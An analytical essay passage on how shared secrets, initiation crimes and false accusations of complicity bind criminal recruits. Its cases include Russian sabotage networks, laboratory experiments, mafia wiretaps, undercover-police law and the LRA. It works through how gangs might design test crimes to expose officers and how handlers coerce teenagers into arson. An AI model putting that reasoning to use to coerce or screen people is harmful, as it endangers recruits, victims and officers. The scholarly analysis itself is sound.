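Reuse shows that "disposable" is wrong if it means that recruits do only one job, but losing them might still matter little. An employer may give the same temporary worker several shifts and still make no effort to keep him. Better evidence of a recruit's value would be that his handlers trained him, protected him or paid him more to stay. RUSI's evidence suggests that handlers often did none of these things, while Riehle's historical cases suggest that they sometimes do.

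The figure of one third may also be too high for recruits in general, because people who do more jobs have more chances of being identified. Suppose that 900 recruits do one job each and 100 do three, and that each job has a 10% chance of eventually exposing the person who did it. Investigators will identify about 90 of the first group and 27 of the second, so repeat recruits will make up 23% of the known cases but only 10% of all recruits. Other errors lower the figure, since someone caught on a first job never gets to do a second, and investigators may miss earlier jobs. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, but ICCT could attribute only 15 German incidents to Russia over four years, so the people nobody has identified may be quite different from those in the datasets.

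Recruits may also become harder to replace. The Insider reports that a growing number of semi-skilled recruits use more complex methods, and that incidents involving explosives rose from 4 to 11 in a year. People who can do this work are presumably scarcer than people who will spray graffiti for a few dollars.

### Joining and staying silent

Hostage theorists can accept nearly all of this and reply that people join for the pay, but some of them stay silent or continue because of the bonds. On their view, a recruit who has already been paid stays quiet because talking would incriminate him.

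When the recruiter knows nothing about the recruit, a supporter of the replacement account can fairly call this ordinary fear of prison, which the principal did nothing to create. But a recruiter who has the recruit's real name, a passport copy or a video could make the recruit's position worse by giving it to the police. If the recruiter is safely abroad, he might risk little by doing so. He then has a one-sided hold over the recruit even if he never planned to use it, though its strength depends on the punishment the recruit can expect.

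RUSI complains that courts often punish low-level saboteurs only for minor arson or vandalism, which does little to deter others. It wants the public to know that the penalties can be as serious as those for terrorism. Heavier penalties may well discourage people from joining, but they also give recruiters more to threaten existing recruits with, unless recruits who come forward can expect a lighter penalty.

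The reply is more convincing for people in the middle of a network. Schuurman found that intelligence officers appeared to work through handlers and intermediaries in compartmentalised hierarchies. An intermediary who knows both the recruits and the people above him can do far more damage than someone who knows only a username, so a hold over him is more useful.

Recruits may also trust each other for reasons unrelated to the principal. ICCT found that about 90% of perpetrators acted with at least one other person, and that friends were important in recruiting the young. War on the Rocks, a website on security affairs, reported that the network behind the red-hand graffiti on the Holocaust memorial in Paris had a traditional structure, in which a case officer in Russia directed an agent who enlisted people from his own circle. The officer could use the agent's existing friendships without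 needing a hostage from each recruit.

### What each account predicts

The accounts differ in what they lead one to expect when a person can refuse a job, go to the police or work again.

| Account | Refusals | Reports to police | Repeat tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostages create trust | Some people won't join because they don't want to give a hostage, but few refuse later | Rare while both sides keep their promises, more common after arrests or offers of leniency | Common, and often with the same partners |
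| Holds are coercion | Few at first if people don't foresee later demands, then more as the demands grow | Most likely early on, or when someone offers a safe way out | Continue even when pay falls or stops |
| Pay and replacement | Common, and the recruiter asks someone else | Depend mainly on whether reporting pays better than working, and do the principal little harm | Continue while the pay is good enough |

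RUSI's proposal to reward people who report recruitment attempts would be a useful test of the replacement account. If that account is right, a modest reward should produce many reports, because the people approached have little loyalty to a stranger who may not pay them. Someone a recruiter already has a hold over has more to lose by reporting, and might need protection or a promise of lighter punishment first.

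Refusals are harder to study. Schuurman's dataset and ICCT's both count people who took part, so a person who ignores a recruiter's message and tells nobody will not appear in either. We therefore can't use these datasets to estimate how often people refuse.

Repeat tasks are easier to count, but all three accounts can explain them. Changes in pay from one job to the next are more informative. ICCT found that recruits often began with simple tasks for small payments, and the tasks and pay then grew together. This favours the replacement account, since a boss with a firm hold over recruits would have less need to offer them more money. The evidence isn't decisive, because the later jobs were also more dangerous.

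A recruit who keeps working after the money stops would be better evidence that the recruiter has a hold over him, but even he might only be hoping to collect what he is owed. Separating the two explanations would require comparing people on the same pay, some with a hold over them and some without.

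## Does sharing compromising information produce cooperation?

Researchers can hardly find criminals who earn the same pay but differ in whether someone has a hold over them, so Gambetta and Przepiorka created that comparison in an experiment with 186 students in Bologna. They used the robbery game described earlier, which they call the venture game.

The students first played eight rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner. Before the coin toss, they chose between staying out, joining and sharing, and joining and running if picked as guard. They didn't know these choices would earn them a label. Anyone who chose to run at least three times was labelled a "hawk" and everyone else a "dove", which produced 94 hawks and 92 doves. The doves were a mixed group that included cautious students who had mostly stayed out. The hawk label served as compromising information because it recorded bad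 behaviour that could later bring a penalty.

The students then continued under one of two sets of rules. The first allowed no penalties. Under the second, a player who had joined a venture with a known hawk could pay €0.50 afterwards to take €4 from that hawk. Both groups played nine rounds in which the computer showed everyone's label, then nine more in which players chose whether to show their own. A hawk who hid the label in those last nine rounds could not be penalised. Partners changed every round, so nobody had a reason to cooperate for the sake of future dealings.

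Two known hawks who had joined a venture could each penalise the other, decline to, or penalise only if the other did. If one chose to penalise and the other had chosen the conditional option, both lost €4. The conditional option therefore let each threaten to retaliate without penalising first.

### Why the penalty should work

Without a penalty, a guard gets €8.50 by running and €6.50 by sharing. If his partner is certain to penalise him, he gets €4.50 by running, €2 less than by sharing.

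A betrayed partner may not impose the penalty, however. If v is the chance that the partner does, the guard expects €8.50 − €4v from running. Sharing, which gives the guard €6.50, is the better choice only if v is above 0.5, meaning that more than half of betrayed partners would punish.

The formula from the discussion of hostages gives the same answer: (h − w) × (d − q) × L > G. In the laboratory, a denunciation always brings the penalty and nothing else does, so d is 1 and q is 0. The penalty, L, is 4 and the gain from running, G, is 2, so h − w must exceed 0.5. Gambetta and Przepiorka also allow for "resentful" doves, who would punish a hawk whatever he did, and calculate that hawks should stay out if they think more than half of doves are resentful.

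Gambetta and Przepiorka's computer search found 269 equilibria between two hawks, meaning pairs of strategies that neither hawk could improve on by changing only their own. In all but four, at least one hawk stays out. In the other four, both hawks join and share because each expects the other to punish a betrayal, which a purely selfish player would not do. But a mild dislike of unfairness is enough to make the threat real. A betrayed player has lost €1 and is €9.50 behind the runner, but can pay €0.50 to narrow the gap to €6. This is worthwhile for anyone willing to give up about 14 cents to narrow the gap by a euro.

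### What the hawks did

The regression tables that Gambetta and Przepiorka published with the paper imply the following choices when two hawks met and knew each other's labels.

| How hawks' labels became known | Penalty possible | Join and share | Join and run | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer showed them | No | 23% | 59% | 18% |
| Computer showed them | Yes | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Both hawks chose to show them | No | 10% | 77% | 13% |
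| Both hawks chose to show them | Yes | 67% | 17% | 17% |

Hawks who chose to show their labels despite the penalty shared almost as often as doves, who shared with each other 75% of the time under the same rules. The difference could have been due to chance. When the computer showed the labels instead, the penalty increased hawks' sharing less, and they still shared far less often than doves did.

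Without a penalty, labelled hawks cooperated no more than they had before anyone had a label. This suggests that the label alone did not make hawks friendlier to each other, although people sometimes favour members of their own group even if the grouping is arbitrary.

The other main result was that the rate at which hawks showed their labels fell by half when a penalty was possible, from about 44% to 22%. Gambetta and Przepiorka had predicted an increase, because the label could bind hawks only if a penalty was possible. Doves showed theirs about 84% of the time under either set of rules.

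At that rate, both players would have shown their labels in only about one in twenty meetings between hawks. The size of the statistical errors suggests that the 67% in the table comes from about a dozen decisions in six or so meetings. With so few decisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 85%, so the failure to find a difference from doves is only weak evidence that the two groups' rates are the same.

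### Did the penalty change people or only sort them?

The hawks chose whether to show their labels despite the penalty. Perhaps those who did had meant to share all along, while those who planned to run kept theirs hidden.

This probably explains part of the rise from 10% to 67%, but it can't easily explain all of it. Without a penalty, hawks revealed a label in about 44 of every 100 chances, and they shared in only four or five of those 44 cases. If the penalty had only deterred half of those 44 reveals, all by hawks planning to run, the remaining 22 would have included the same four or five sharers, or about 20%. Unless the rest of the rise was luck, some hawks shared who otherwise would not have. Even so, the penalty itself may not have persuaded them. A hawk who reveals a label under threat of a penalty probably intends to share, and a partner who realises this has a better reason to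 join and share too. In Raub's terms, the label may have worked as a signal as well as a bond.

The rounds in which the computer showed the labels avoid this problem, because hawks could not hide theirs. In these rounds, the penalty raised sharing from 23% to 39%. At those rates, two hawks would both join and then split the money in about 29% of meetings, up from 19%. Gambetta and Przepiorka calculate that chance alone would produce a difference this large in the hawks' choices only about 3% of the time. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because their calculation allows for repeated choices by the same student but not for students in one session influencing each other. These rounds are still the better evidence that compromising information can bind people, but the effect is much smaller than among volunteers.

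### Were the others wrong to hide?

Gambetta and Przepiorka describe most of their hawks as "unsophisticated opportunists" who failed to see the advantage of making themselves vulnerable. Hiding a label fooled nobody, since other players assumed that anyone who did so was a hawk.

But hiding did protect them from the penalty. Showing the label created a mutual bond only if the partner was also a hawk and also showed it. About half the players were hawks and they revealed 22% of the time, so a hawk who showed the label would form such a bond in roughly 11% of meetings. In the rest, the hawk would give a dove or a hidden hawk a hold without getting one in return. A hawk who expected the others to hide therefore had a good reason to hide too. This makes an exchange of secrets hard to start, and probably harder for anonymous students than for two burglars who can talk beforehand.

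When a hawk met a dove, only the dove could impose a penalty, so these meetings show the effect of a one-sided hold. When the computer showed the labels, the penalty raised the share of doves willing to join a hawk from about 33% to 74%. But the share of hawks willing to join a dove fell from 93% to 45%, so a venture could go ahead in about a third of meetings either way. Hawks who did join were less likely to run. Some doves took advantage of being safe from a penalty, and 24% of them planned to run when they met a hawk, compared with 6% when they met another dove. The hold made the holder more trusting and the other player more wary, as the first two accounts both predict.

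The label differs from a real criminal secret in two ways that have opposite effects on cooperation. First, it recorded a habit of cheating partners, which is about the worst thing a prospective partner could learn about someone. Confessing to a burglary is less discouraging. Second, punishing a hawk cost 50 cents and carried no risk, whereas someone who denounces a real accomplice has to talk to the police.

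### What the wiretaps recorded

Campana and Varese looked for the same effect in their police wiretaps of people with much more to lose. The Camorra clan had branches in Scotland and the Netherlands, and its 51 members had about 1,400 contacts with each other. The Russian group had moved from Moscow to Rome in the 1990s, and its 22 members had 295 contacts with each other.

For each group, Campana and Varese built a grid with a row and a column for every member, and filled each cell with the number of times that pair had been in contact. Other grids recorded which pairs had shared information about violent acts, which had family ties and which did the same kind of work. They then used a regression to estimate how many more contacts there were between pairs who had shared information about violent acts than between otherwise similar pairs who had not.

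To test whether such a link could be chance, Campana and Varese shuffled the members' names at random thousands of times and repeated the regression after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give as strong a link as the real data, chance is an unlikely explanation. They didn't use the usual test because it assumes that every pair is a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong here because one talkative boss appears in dozens of pairs.

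In both groups, pairs who had shared information about violence were in contact more often. Family ties also went with more contact, but less strongly, even in the Camorra clan, where many members were related. Campana reports in an article for the RCMP that the link with violence also held for work that required no violence, such as obtaining clean bank accounts. Contact over such work is better evidence of a bond, because two men planning a shooting have to talk about violence whether or not it binds them.

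In Washington Monthly, the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes more evidence from the study. The Camorra boss told all the gunmen in a murder to shoot at the same time, each at least once. Campana and Varese interpret this as making each man a hostage to the others. The order suggests that the boss wanted them all to be guilty, an intention that cannot be inferred from the counts of phone calls.

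### Which came first?

People who work together learn about each other's crimes. This could explain why criminals who cooperate hold compromising information about each other, even if that information does nothing to keep them cooperating.

Suppose that two criminals have a 2% chance of mentioning a violent act in each phone call, and that knowing about such acts has no effect on anyone's loyalty. A pair who speak five times will have about a 10% chance of discussing violence, while a pair who speak 50 times will have about a 64% chance. A researcher would then find that pairs who had discussed violence were in contact far more often, even though sharing this information had not brought them together. The risk of being misled is greatest if the researcher uses the same calls to measure both how often pairs speak and whether they discuss violence.

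This also makes the comparison with kinship unfair, because family ties don't grow with contact in the same way. The study also measured kinship rather narrowly in the Camorra clan, by whether members were close relatives of the boss. Two cousins unrelated to him would not have counted as kin, which may have made family look less important than it was.

Trust could also come before the sharing. A man who has worked safely with someone for ten years may tell him about a murder because he already trusts him. Senior members may both know more secrets and make more calls. Violent people may also like each other's company. *Homophily, Peer Effects, and Dishonesty* reports an experiment in which people could lie about their performance for money. Those who cheated when alone preferred similar people as peers, while the others showed no such preference.

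The finding about non-violent work doesn't settle this, because two trusted lieutenants would discuss both murders and bank accounts. Frequent contact also doesn't prove that people kept their promises, since someone may phone a partner every day to demand money the partner owes.

The order of events would be more informative. If two members learned of each other's crimes by accident and only then began to work together, reverse causation would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also study pairs whose shared secret the police had already uncovered. If the secret held them together, they should cooperate less once neither can use it as a threat.

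A later study of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, gives family ties more weight. In *Ties to Trust*, Paternoster (2024) applied a similar network regression to three investigations and found that kinship encouraged members of the same local clan to work together, while cooperation between clans depended mainly on the formal hierarchy. Paternoster compared kinship with rank and membership but did not test shared knowledge of violence, so the study does not replicate Campana and Varese's. It does suggest that their ranking of violence above family may not apply to other mafias. The importance of rank also fits the simpler explanation that people cooperate because their superiors tell them to.

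### Partners who cheat together

The people most willing to break the rules with a criminal may also be the most willing to betray him, a problem Gambetta calls the villain's paradox. In *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma*, Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is true and whether information about partners helps. In their experiment, 378 students in Rome first rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results, knowing that higher numbers paid more.

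The students then played 30 rounds of a game in fixed groups of six. Anyone could stay out for 2 units of money. Those who joined worked in pairs. The first player rolled a die and reported a number. The second saw that report, then rolled and reported a number too. If the reported numbers matched, each player earned that number. If the second player reported exactly one less than the first, the second earned the sum and the first got nothing. Otherwise, neither earned anything.

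Two players who both falsely report a six earn 6 each, at the experimenters' expense. But once the first has reported a six, the second can report a five and take 11. If the first player expects this, the only safe report is a one, because the second player cannot go lower. Both players then earn 1, less than the 2 they would have got by staying out. Two completely honest players would also do worse than by staying out, averaging 1.07 each. The game is therefore worth joining only with someone who will lie to the experimenters and still treat a partner fairly.

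Most students joined, and many regretted it. When they could see only their current partner's last report, the second player undercut the first in 37% to 39% of pairings, and both reported a six in only 9% to 12%. Knowing which group member they were paired with made little difference. When everyone could see the whole group's last reports and who had made them, undercutting fell to 31% and pairs of sixes rose to 39%. Even then, a quarter of second players who saw a six took the 11.

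The private die rolls support the paradox. For each extra point in their average reported roll, students were 5.6 percentage points more likely to undercut a partner. But students who reported higher rolls were no more likely to join the game, so willingness to take part did not predict who would cheat.

The students had no compromising information to hold against each other, so the experiment tests the alternative solution, reputation. Public information helped here, but hawks in the venture game gained nothing from knowing each other's labels when there was no penalty. This is probably because a student in Rome who undercut a partner had to find a new one in the same small group, while a hawk in Bologna met a random stranger every round. Criminals seldom have such information about each other, as Andrighetto and colleagues note, so secrets might be more useful to them.

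Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the venture game by December 2026. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2023) released their data from February and March 2016 in *Replication files*, so other researchers can at least check the analysis. Price-fixing experiments come closest to a second test, since players in them have reported partners to the authorities to punish them for breaking a deal.

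The game played in Rome would be easy to adapt to test whether sharing secrets reduces undercutting when reputation can't. Before the game, the students also did a task in which they could profit by lying to another student, and 37% of the senders lied. Unlike the private die rolls, these lies are on record, so partners could then exchange the evidence and pay to have a liar fined. The experiment still wouldn't cover a captive with nothing to confess, who has to commit an offence before having a secret to share.

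## Do initiation crimes bind recruits or only expose police?

Schelling proposed that a captive with nothing to confess do something disgraceful in front of the kidnapper. Some criminal groups expect much the same of newcomers. An initiation crime is an offence a recruit must commit to gain admission or promotion. A test crime is one a group demands because it expects an undercover officer to refuse. The same offence may serve both purposes, so it can be hard to tell why a group demands it.

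Gambetta and Przepiorka write that an initiation crime serves to show a novice's "skills and mettle" and to give the group incriminating evidence to use against him. It may also keep out undercover police. Even if the group never threatens the recruit, the crime may prevent him from returning to ordinary life, so that he stays because nobody else will accept him.

### What each purpose would look like

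A group should choose different crimes for these purposes and make different exceptions.

| Purpose | The crime should be | The group could excuse | Who should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of skill | Similar to the work ahead | Anyone whose work it already knows | The group |
| Screening out police | Something officers may not do | A cousin or a childhood friend | The group |
| Evidence to hold | Serious, provable and unsolved | Anyone it already has evidence against | The group, but not the police |
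| No way back | Something family and neighbours wouldn't forgive | Anyone with no home to return to | Family and neighbours |

A group that wants a hold over a recruit should keep his crime quiet, because it can no longer threaten to expose him once the police find out. If it wants to cut him off from home instead, it should make sure that everyone there hears about the crime, or at least that he thinks they have.

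The Camorra boss who ordered every gunman in a murder to fire at least once probably wanted evidence against each of them. The men already worked for him, so he had little need to test them. The extra shots didn't show how skilled they were, and he didn't need the neighbours to know who had fired.

However, a crime committed on a group's orders is riskier to report than the guard's old burglary, because the leader who ordered it is also guilty. Recruits also give evidence against themselves without getting any in return, and Gambetta and Przepiorka reason that people will accept this one-sided risk only for a high reward. A gang with little to offer should therefore attract few recruits.

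### How a test crime works

A test crime is a useful signal that a recruit is not a police officer only if an officer would lose much more by committing it than a real recruit would.

Suppose a real recruit values joining a gang at 50 and the police value getting an officer inside at 60. The gang demands a burglary, which involves risk and effort that the recruit counts as a loss of 10. If the police forbid their officers to commit burglaries, an officer who commits one might lose 100, because it would end his career and ruin the prosecution. The recruit agrees and the officer refuses. But if the officer's superiors can authorise the burglary, his loss may fall to 5. He then agrees as well, and the gang cannot tell him from a real recruit.

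The gang could now demand a serious assault, which the officer's superiors won't authorise. The officer would again lose 100 by committing it, while a recruit would lose 30. The test works again, but someone gets beaten up, and recruits who value membership at less than 30 won't join. If the police could authorise assaults too, the gang would have to demand a murder. A recruit would lose 80 by committing one, so none would join. More permissive rules for officers make minor tests useless and push gangs towards worse ones, until the gangs run out of willing recruits.

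Even a good test will cast suspicion on many real recruits. If one applicant in 20 is an officer, and the demand to commit a crime deters 90% of officers but only 10% of real recruits, then only about one in 170 of those who pass will be an officer. But about two-thirds of those who refuse will be real recruits, so a gang that attacks everyone who refuses will mostly attack people who aren't police.

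Real tests are often much milder. Joh (2009) explains in *Breaking the Law to Enforce It*, an American law review article, that criminals try to expose suspected officers by inviting them to break the law, often by using drugs. Some officers get out of it by saying they have to go straight to work, pretending to take the drug, or accusing the dealer of being an undercover officer. These tactics work best in brief deals and are harder to keep up for an officer who spends months with the same people.

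Taking the drug may not be enough either. Dealers told one researcher that they also watched for scruffiness that seemed staged, a military bearing and eyes too alive for an addict's. No admission test can detect a genuine criminal who decides to inform years later, as O'Keefe did.

### What the law lets officers do

The FBI's 2002 guidelines, still in force when Joh wrote, called such acts "otherwise illegal activity". The head of a field office could let agents pay bribes, buy stolen goods, make controlled deliveries of drugs, or launder up to $1 million in no more than five transactions. Other felonies needed approval from a review committee and a senior official at headquarters. Agents could not take part in violence except in self-defence. Establishing or maintaining a false identity was one permitted reason for authorising a crime, so agents could get permission to pass some tests.

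These guidelines did not have the force of law, and most American police work for state or local forces with their own rules. In a 1994 survey, only 62 of 89 police departments had written guidelines for undercover work, and more than half of those dealt mainly with things like equipment and forms. Where there are no written rules, a dealer can't look up what officers would refuse to do, which makes a test harder to design. But officers who face a test also have little guidance.

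The UK's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021* lets officials authorise crimes by undercover officers and civilian informants. The official must believe that the crime is proportionate and that it is necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting crime or disorder, or for the country's economic well-being. He must also consider whether lawful conduct could reasonably achieve the same thing. He must notify a judicial commissioner within seven days, but doesn't need the commissioner's approval beforehand. The bodies with this power include the police, MI5, the Food Standards Agency and the Gambling Commission.

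The government deliberately left a list of forbidden crimes out of the Act. In a reply that appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Legislative Scrutiny* (2021), it argued that criminals and terrorists could use such a list as a checklist, and that some groups might demand "heinous crimes" from recruits because an infiltrator could never commit them. It also worried that people whom a group wrongly suspects might clear themselves by committing a crime they would otherwise have avoided.

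Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already challenged the checklist argument in its report *Legislative Scrutiny* (2020). Canada and Australia publish limits even though criminals there can test infiltrators too. Canada's security intelligence statute rules out causing death or bodily harm, torture and sexual violation, among other things. The British bill also let a minister ban particular conduct by a published order, which would give criminals a list. The government maintained that the Human Rights Act already prevented officials from authorising killing or torture, but the committee pointed out that a gang able to study limits in the new law could presumably study that Act too.

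The committee's argument is more convincing than the government's for the gravest crimes. Any gang can guess that the police won't authorise a murder, so it would learn nothing new from an explicit ban. The government's case is stronger for crimes such as arson or a beating, because a gang that doesn't know whether an officer could get permission can't be sure what a refusal or an agreement means. The government insisted that such testing happens but cited no cases.

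It similarly argued that if the law barred children from authorised crime, gangs would know that no child working for them could be an informant, and might force more children to commit offences. But officials had authorised only 17 people under 18 as covert sources of any kind between January 2015 and December 2018. A gang could already be nearly certain that a particular child was not one of them, so the remaining doubt can't have protected many children.

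It isn't clear how often British sources need to commit crimes. A government factsheet on the *Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Bill* called participation "essential and inescapable", because sources who stay out of crime will not be credible. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office inspects these operations, said in the annual report for 2019 that agencies used this tactic very infrequently, and that sources usually played a minor role in an offence others had already planned. MI5 may account for some of the difference, because its agents do different work from police informants. But if most police sources manage without committing crimes, most gangs are probably not testing them very hard.

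Closed online forums for child abuse material often require applicants to supply an abuse image as an entry test. Since 2020, German law has let investigators supply computer-generated images instead, with a court's approval. Forums might respond by asking for written instructions for abuse, so when the Bundestag, the German parliament, made it a crime to distribute or possess such texts in 2021, it exempted investigators under certain conditions. The gang in the burglary example responded to a rule change by demanding something worse, and the German legislators tried to anticipate that kind of response. They can't keep adding exemptions as the demands get worse, because no exemption could let an officer harm a real child.

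Gambetta and Przepiorka give online abuse rings as an example of mutual holding, since each member has evidence against the others. The German exemption weakens the test, but genuine members are still bound to each other. An officer who acts within the exemption has committed no offence, so evidence of what he did gives nobody a hold over him.

### What it costs to let officers pass

An authorised crime can still have a victim. A federal judge wrote in 1973 that it would be "unthinkable" to let government agents instigate robberies and beatings merely to gather evidence against a gang. Joh observes that American courts have seldom found that agents went too far, and prosecutors hardly ever charge undercover officers.

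Undercover work also harms the officers. Joh cites studies that link it with drug and alcohol abuse, corruption and paranoia, and describes a Massachusetts officer who became addicted to heroin while assigned to infiltrate the drug trade. Some departments prefer inexperienced officers because criminals are less likely to recognise them. New York police sent one detective straight from the academy into a two-year role among suspected Islamic extremists with no undercover training. Joh argues that permission to commit crimes adds to the strain, because an officer who takes drugs to keep his cover may find it hard to tell when he is taking them for himself.

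Secrecy makes it difficult to weigh all this against the arrests that result. Joh proposes that the police should regularly publish how often their officers take part in crimes and what kinds, as Canadian law has required since 2001. A gang could learn little from past figures about what a particular officer will refuse to do, so the fear of giving gangs a checklist is not a strong objection to publishing them. In the UK, IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* mentions a review of undercover operatives that found good levels of compliance. This is reassuring only if the rules themselves are strict enough.

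There are reasons to want strict rules. In 1989 loyalist paramilitaries murdered the Belfast lawyer Pat Finucane, and a 2012 review found that state employees had "actively furthered and facilitated" the killing. Undercover agents had infiltrated the group responsible. An agent trusted by a violent group can be very useful, and his handlers may be reluctant to lose him by preventing a crime.

### Do the crimes bind anyone?

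Gambetta and Przepiorka describe the evidence from gangs, politics and student societies as anecdotal. It also has the same weakness as the results of their experiment with hawks. A man who robs a shop to join a gang and then stays for ten years may have been devoted to the gang before the robbery. To find out whether the crime kept him in the gang, one would want to study people who had no choice about joining or about what they did.

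The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group led by the spirit medium Joseph Kony, began fighting the Ugandan government in 1988 and abducted an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 young people. Its raiders took people almost at random rather than choosing those most likely to be loyal, so the abductions approximate a random experiment. *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion* (Beber and Blattman, 2013) draws on a survey of 1,360 young people from northern Uganda, 688 of whom the LRA had abducted, and on interviews with more than 100 former abductees.

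Commanders forced 26% of the abductees to harm or kill a civilian, and 23% to desecrate a corpse. Twelve per cent reported having to kill a relative or close friend. Beber and Blattman conclude that these acts broke down resistance and hardened recruits to violence but, more importantly, tied them to the group by making them expect rejection at home.

The ages of those forced to do this support that reading. The share who had to harm their families fell by 0.9 percentage points with each year of age. Kony was more suspicious of adults, who might be spies or government soldiers, so a test for infiltrators should have fallen mostly on them. Young children were also the least able fighters, and commanders waited longest to give them guns, so the acts were probably not a test of skill either. But children may have been easier to force, which would produce the same pattern.

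If the LRA forced abductees to commit crimes in order to keep them permanently, it mostly failed. About 82% of all abductees eventually came back alive. Fewer than 1% were still with the group when Beber and Blattman wrote, and the two researchers presume that the rest had died. The survey reached only people who returned, so it could have missed those whom a crime had kept in the LRA. But of every 100 abductees, about 82 came home, and about 21 of those 82 had harmed or killed a civilian on orders. Even if all 18 who never returned had done the same and had stayed because of it, more than half of those who had committed such a crime would have come back.

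The LRA released some abductees. Of the others who left, 61% escaped at night or while foraging, 32% escaped during battle and the army rescued 7%. The crimes may have delayed escapes without preventing them. Abductees aged 11 to 13 stayed for about a year on average, and those in their mid-twenties for about four and a half months. But children were also more likely to believe the LRA's promises and less likely to know where they were, which gave them other reasons to stay longer. Beber and Blattman compared abductees by age, not by whether they had committed an atrocity, so their results can't separate these causes.

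Kony evidently didn't think the crimes were enough to keep recruits from leaving. Commanders told abductees that rebels would hunt down anyone who escaped, and that people at home would never take back a killer. Former members recalled that when the Ugandan government offered an amnesty in 2000, Kony banned radios and kept the offer secret even from officers. Commanders told those who heard of it anyway that it was a trick and that the army would kill them.

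These lies mattered because a recruit's decision to go home depends on what he expects to find there. Say an abductee rates staying with the LRA at −40, a normal life at home at 20, and rejection by his family at −100. Leaving aside the danger of escaping, he should go if he thinks the chance of acceptance is above 50%. A radio broadcast that raises his estimate from 30% to 70% can change his mind even though his crime is no less serious. Beber and Blattman therefore recommend countering such propaganda and making sure that children who return have opportunities at least as good as those of adults.

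A gang member who volunteered might find it harder to return home than an abducted child would, because he can't say that someone forced him. But he may never have left home, and his friends and family may already be in the gang. The Ugandan evidence is therefore a better guide to the effects forced crimes can have than to how firmly a voluntary crime binds a gang member.

### How the demand can backfire

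Atrocities also drove some people out of the LRA. One long-term abductee had expected the rebels to win, but after watching them kill civilians, loot and fight without success, he decided they were wasting their time and escaped.

For an ordinary gang, the more immediate problem is that crimes bring investigations. If a gang requires each recruit to commit a robbery, and the police solve one robbery in ten, then by the time 20 recruits have done it, there is about an 88% chance that the police have caught at least one of them, and he will know who sent him.

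A more serious crime can make a weaker bond. In the earlier example, the threat to report an old burglary was worth 80. A murder might carry ten times the punishment, or 1,000. But if the police would solve 85% of murders without help and 90% with it, reporting the recruit adds only five percentage points to the chance of punishment, and the threat is worth 50. The gang then has a smaller hold over the recruit and also faces a murder investigation.

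Violent tests also favour the wrong recruits, since people who enjoy violence find them easiest to pass. If 100 people apply and ten of them enjoy violence, all ten might agree to commit an assault while only 30 of the other 90 do. Those who enjoy violence would then make up a quarter of the recruits, up from a tenth of the applicants. They may be useful for a while, but a group that wants to avoid attention will have trouble restraining them.

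A recruit who has killed on a leader's orders faces a long sentence and can name the person who gave the order. The crime that should have kept him quiet therefore gives him a strong reason to talk to prosecutors and valuable evidence to trade. A recruit who has only stolen a car has less reason to fear prison and less evidence to offer.

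## Can people be trapped by complicity they did not choose?

InternetUA's *У Тернополі затримали студента за підозрою у підпалах авто* (2026) gives the Ukrainian security service's account of a 19-year-old student in the Ukrainian city of Ternopil. Unlike a recruit who knowingly commits a robbery to join a gang, he thought he was only sending the location of a restaurant to a girl he had met through a dating chatbot. A man claiming to be from the cyber police then told him that the girl was a Russian spy, that sending the coordinates had made him her accomplice, and that he could make up for it by joining a secret operation. The student set fire to two vans in different parts of the city. Officers arrested him while he was on a video call with the man, who was actually a Russian handler.

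The handler used retroactive complicity, which means telling someone, after an act they thought harmless or minor, that they are now guilty and must continue. The student obeyed partly because he feared punishment, as a blackmail victim would, but he had no guilty secret, and the handler's hold over him rested on his false beliefs.

### A hold that rests on mistakes

Suppose the student counts a prison sentence as a loss of 100. He thinks he has an 80% chance of going to prison for sending the location unless he cooperates, so he expects to lose 80 by refusing. He also thinks the police have approved the fires and puts his risk of prison for setting them at 5%, so he expects to lose only 5 by obeying. In reality, the chance of prison might be 1% for sending a restaurant's location and 70% for burning two vans. In that case, he has accepted an expected loss of 70, when hanging up would have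 left him with an expected loss of 1.

A robber who gives his partner proof of an old burglary is much less likely to make this mistake, because he committed the burglary and knows at least as much about it as his partner does. He can also estimate for himself how likely he is to be punished, and how severely, if his partner denounces him. The student got both estimates from the man who wanted to frighten him. That man also couldn't have carried out his threat, because the real police would be very unlikely to prosecute someone for telling a girl where a restaurant was.

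The student probably misjudged the benefit of reporting as well. Someone who believes he is already talking to the police has no obvious reason to call them. A person who realises the caller is a criminal may still keep quiet because he thinks reporting the caller means confessing.

At first, one conversation with a parent or a real police officer could break a hold like this, whereas a robber can't undo a real burglary by asking for advice. But the hold becomes real once the target obeys. After the first fire, the student had committed an offence that carries up to ten years in prison, and the handler knew about it, so learning that he had done nothing wrong by sending the location would no longer have freed him.

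The student may not have noticed the change, because he believed that each fire was helping to clear his name. An ordinary blackmail victim knows that each new crime makes his position worse, and may eventually decide to confess.

He may have burned the vans out of patriotism as much as fear, because the handler told him that Russian agents had put radio beacons on them to guide drones. In that case he was deceived more than trapped. The published account mentions both motives but doesn't show which mattered more. Most evidence for this kind of hold has the same limitation, because it comes from cases that police and security services have chosen to publicise.

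### Fake officers and invented charges

Two boys in the Kyiv region, aged 16 and 17, had a similar experience in October 2026, according to a Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) statement relayed in InternetUA's *Росіяни вербували підлітків через чати знайомств* (2026). Each had been looking for a girlfriend in Telegram chats and met a girl whose account was fake. When the girls disappeared, a man claiming to be an SSU officer told each boy that his new friend was under arrest for treason and that he could be charged as her accomplice. The 17-year-old set fire to several lorries in Boryspil, near Kyiv, and officers caught him when he went back to burn more. The 16-year-old was told to obstruct lorries on a road, but the SSU discovered the plan before he could do it.

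In November a 17-year-old travelled to Kyiv to meet a girl from a dating app, but instead got a phone call from another supposed SSU officer. He burned a minibus that he thought belonged to a Russian agent. The police account in InternetUA's *У Києві затримали двох паліїв авто, які діяли за вказівками російських кураторів* (2026) also describes a 24-year-old who agreed to burn a car for $800, which he never received. Both are suspects under the same article on intentional damage by arson, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. The boy's belief may affect his sentence, but it didn't reduce the charge.

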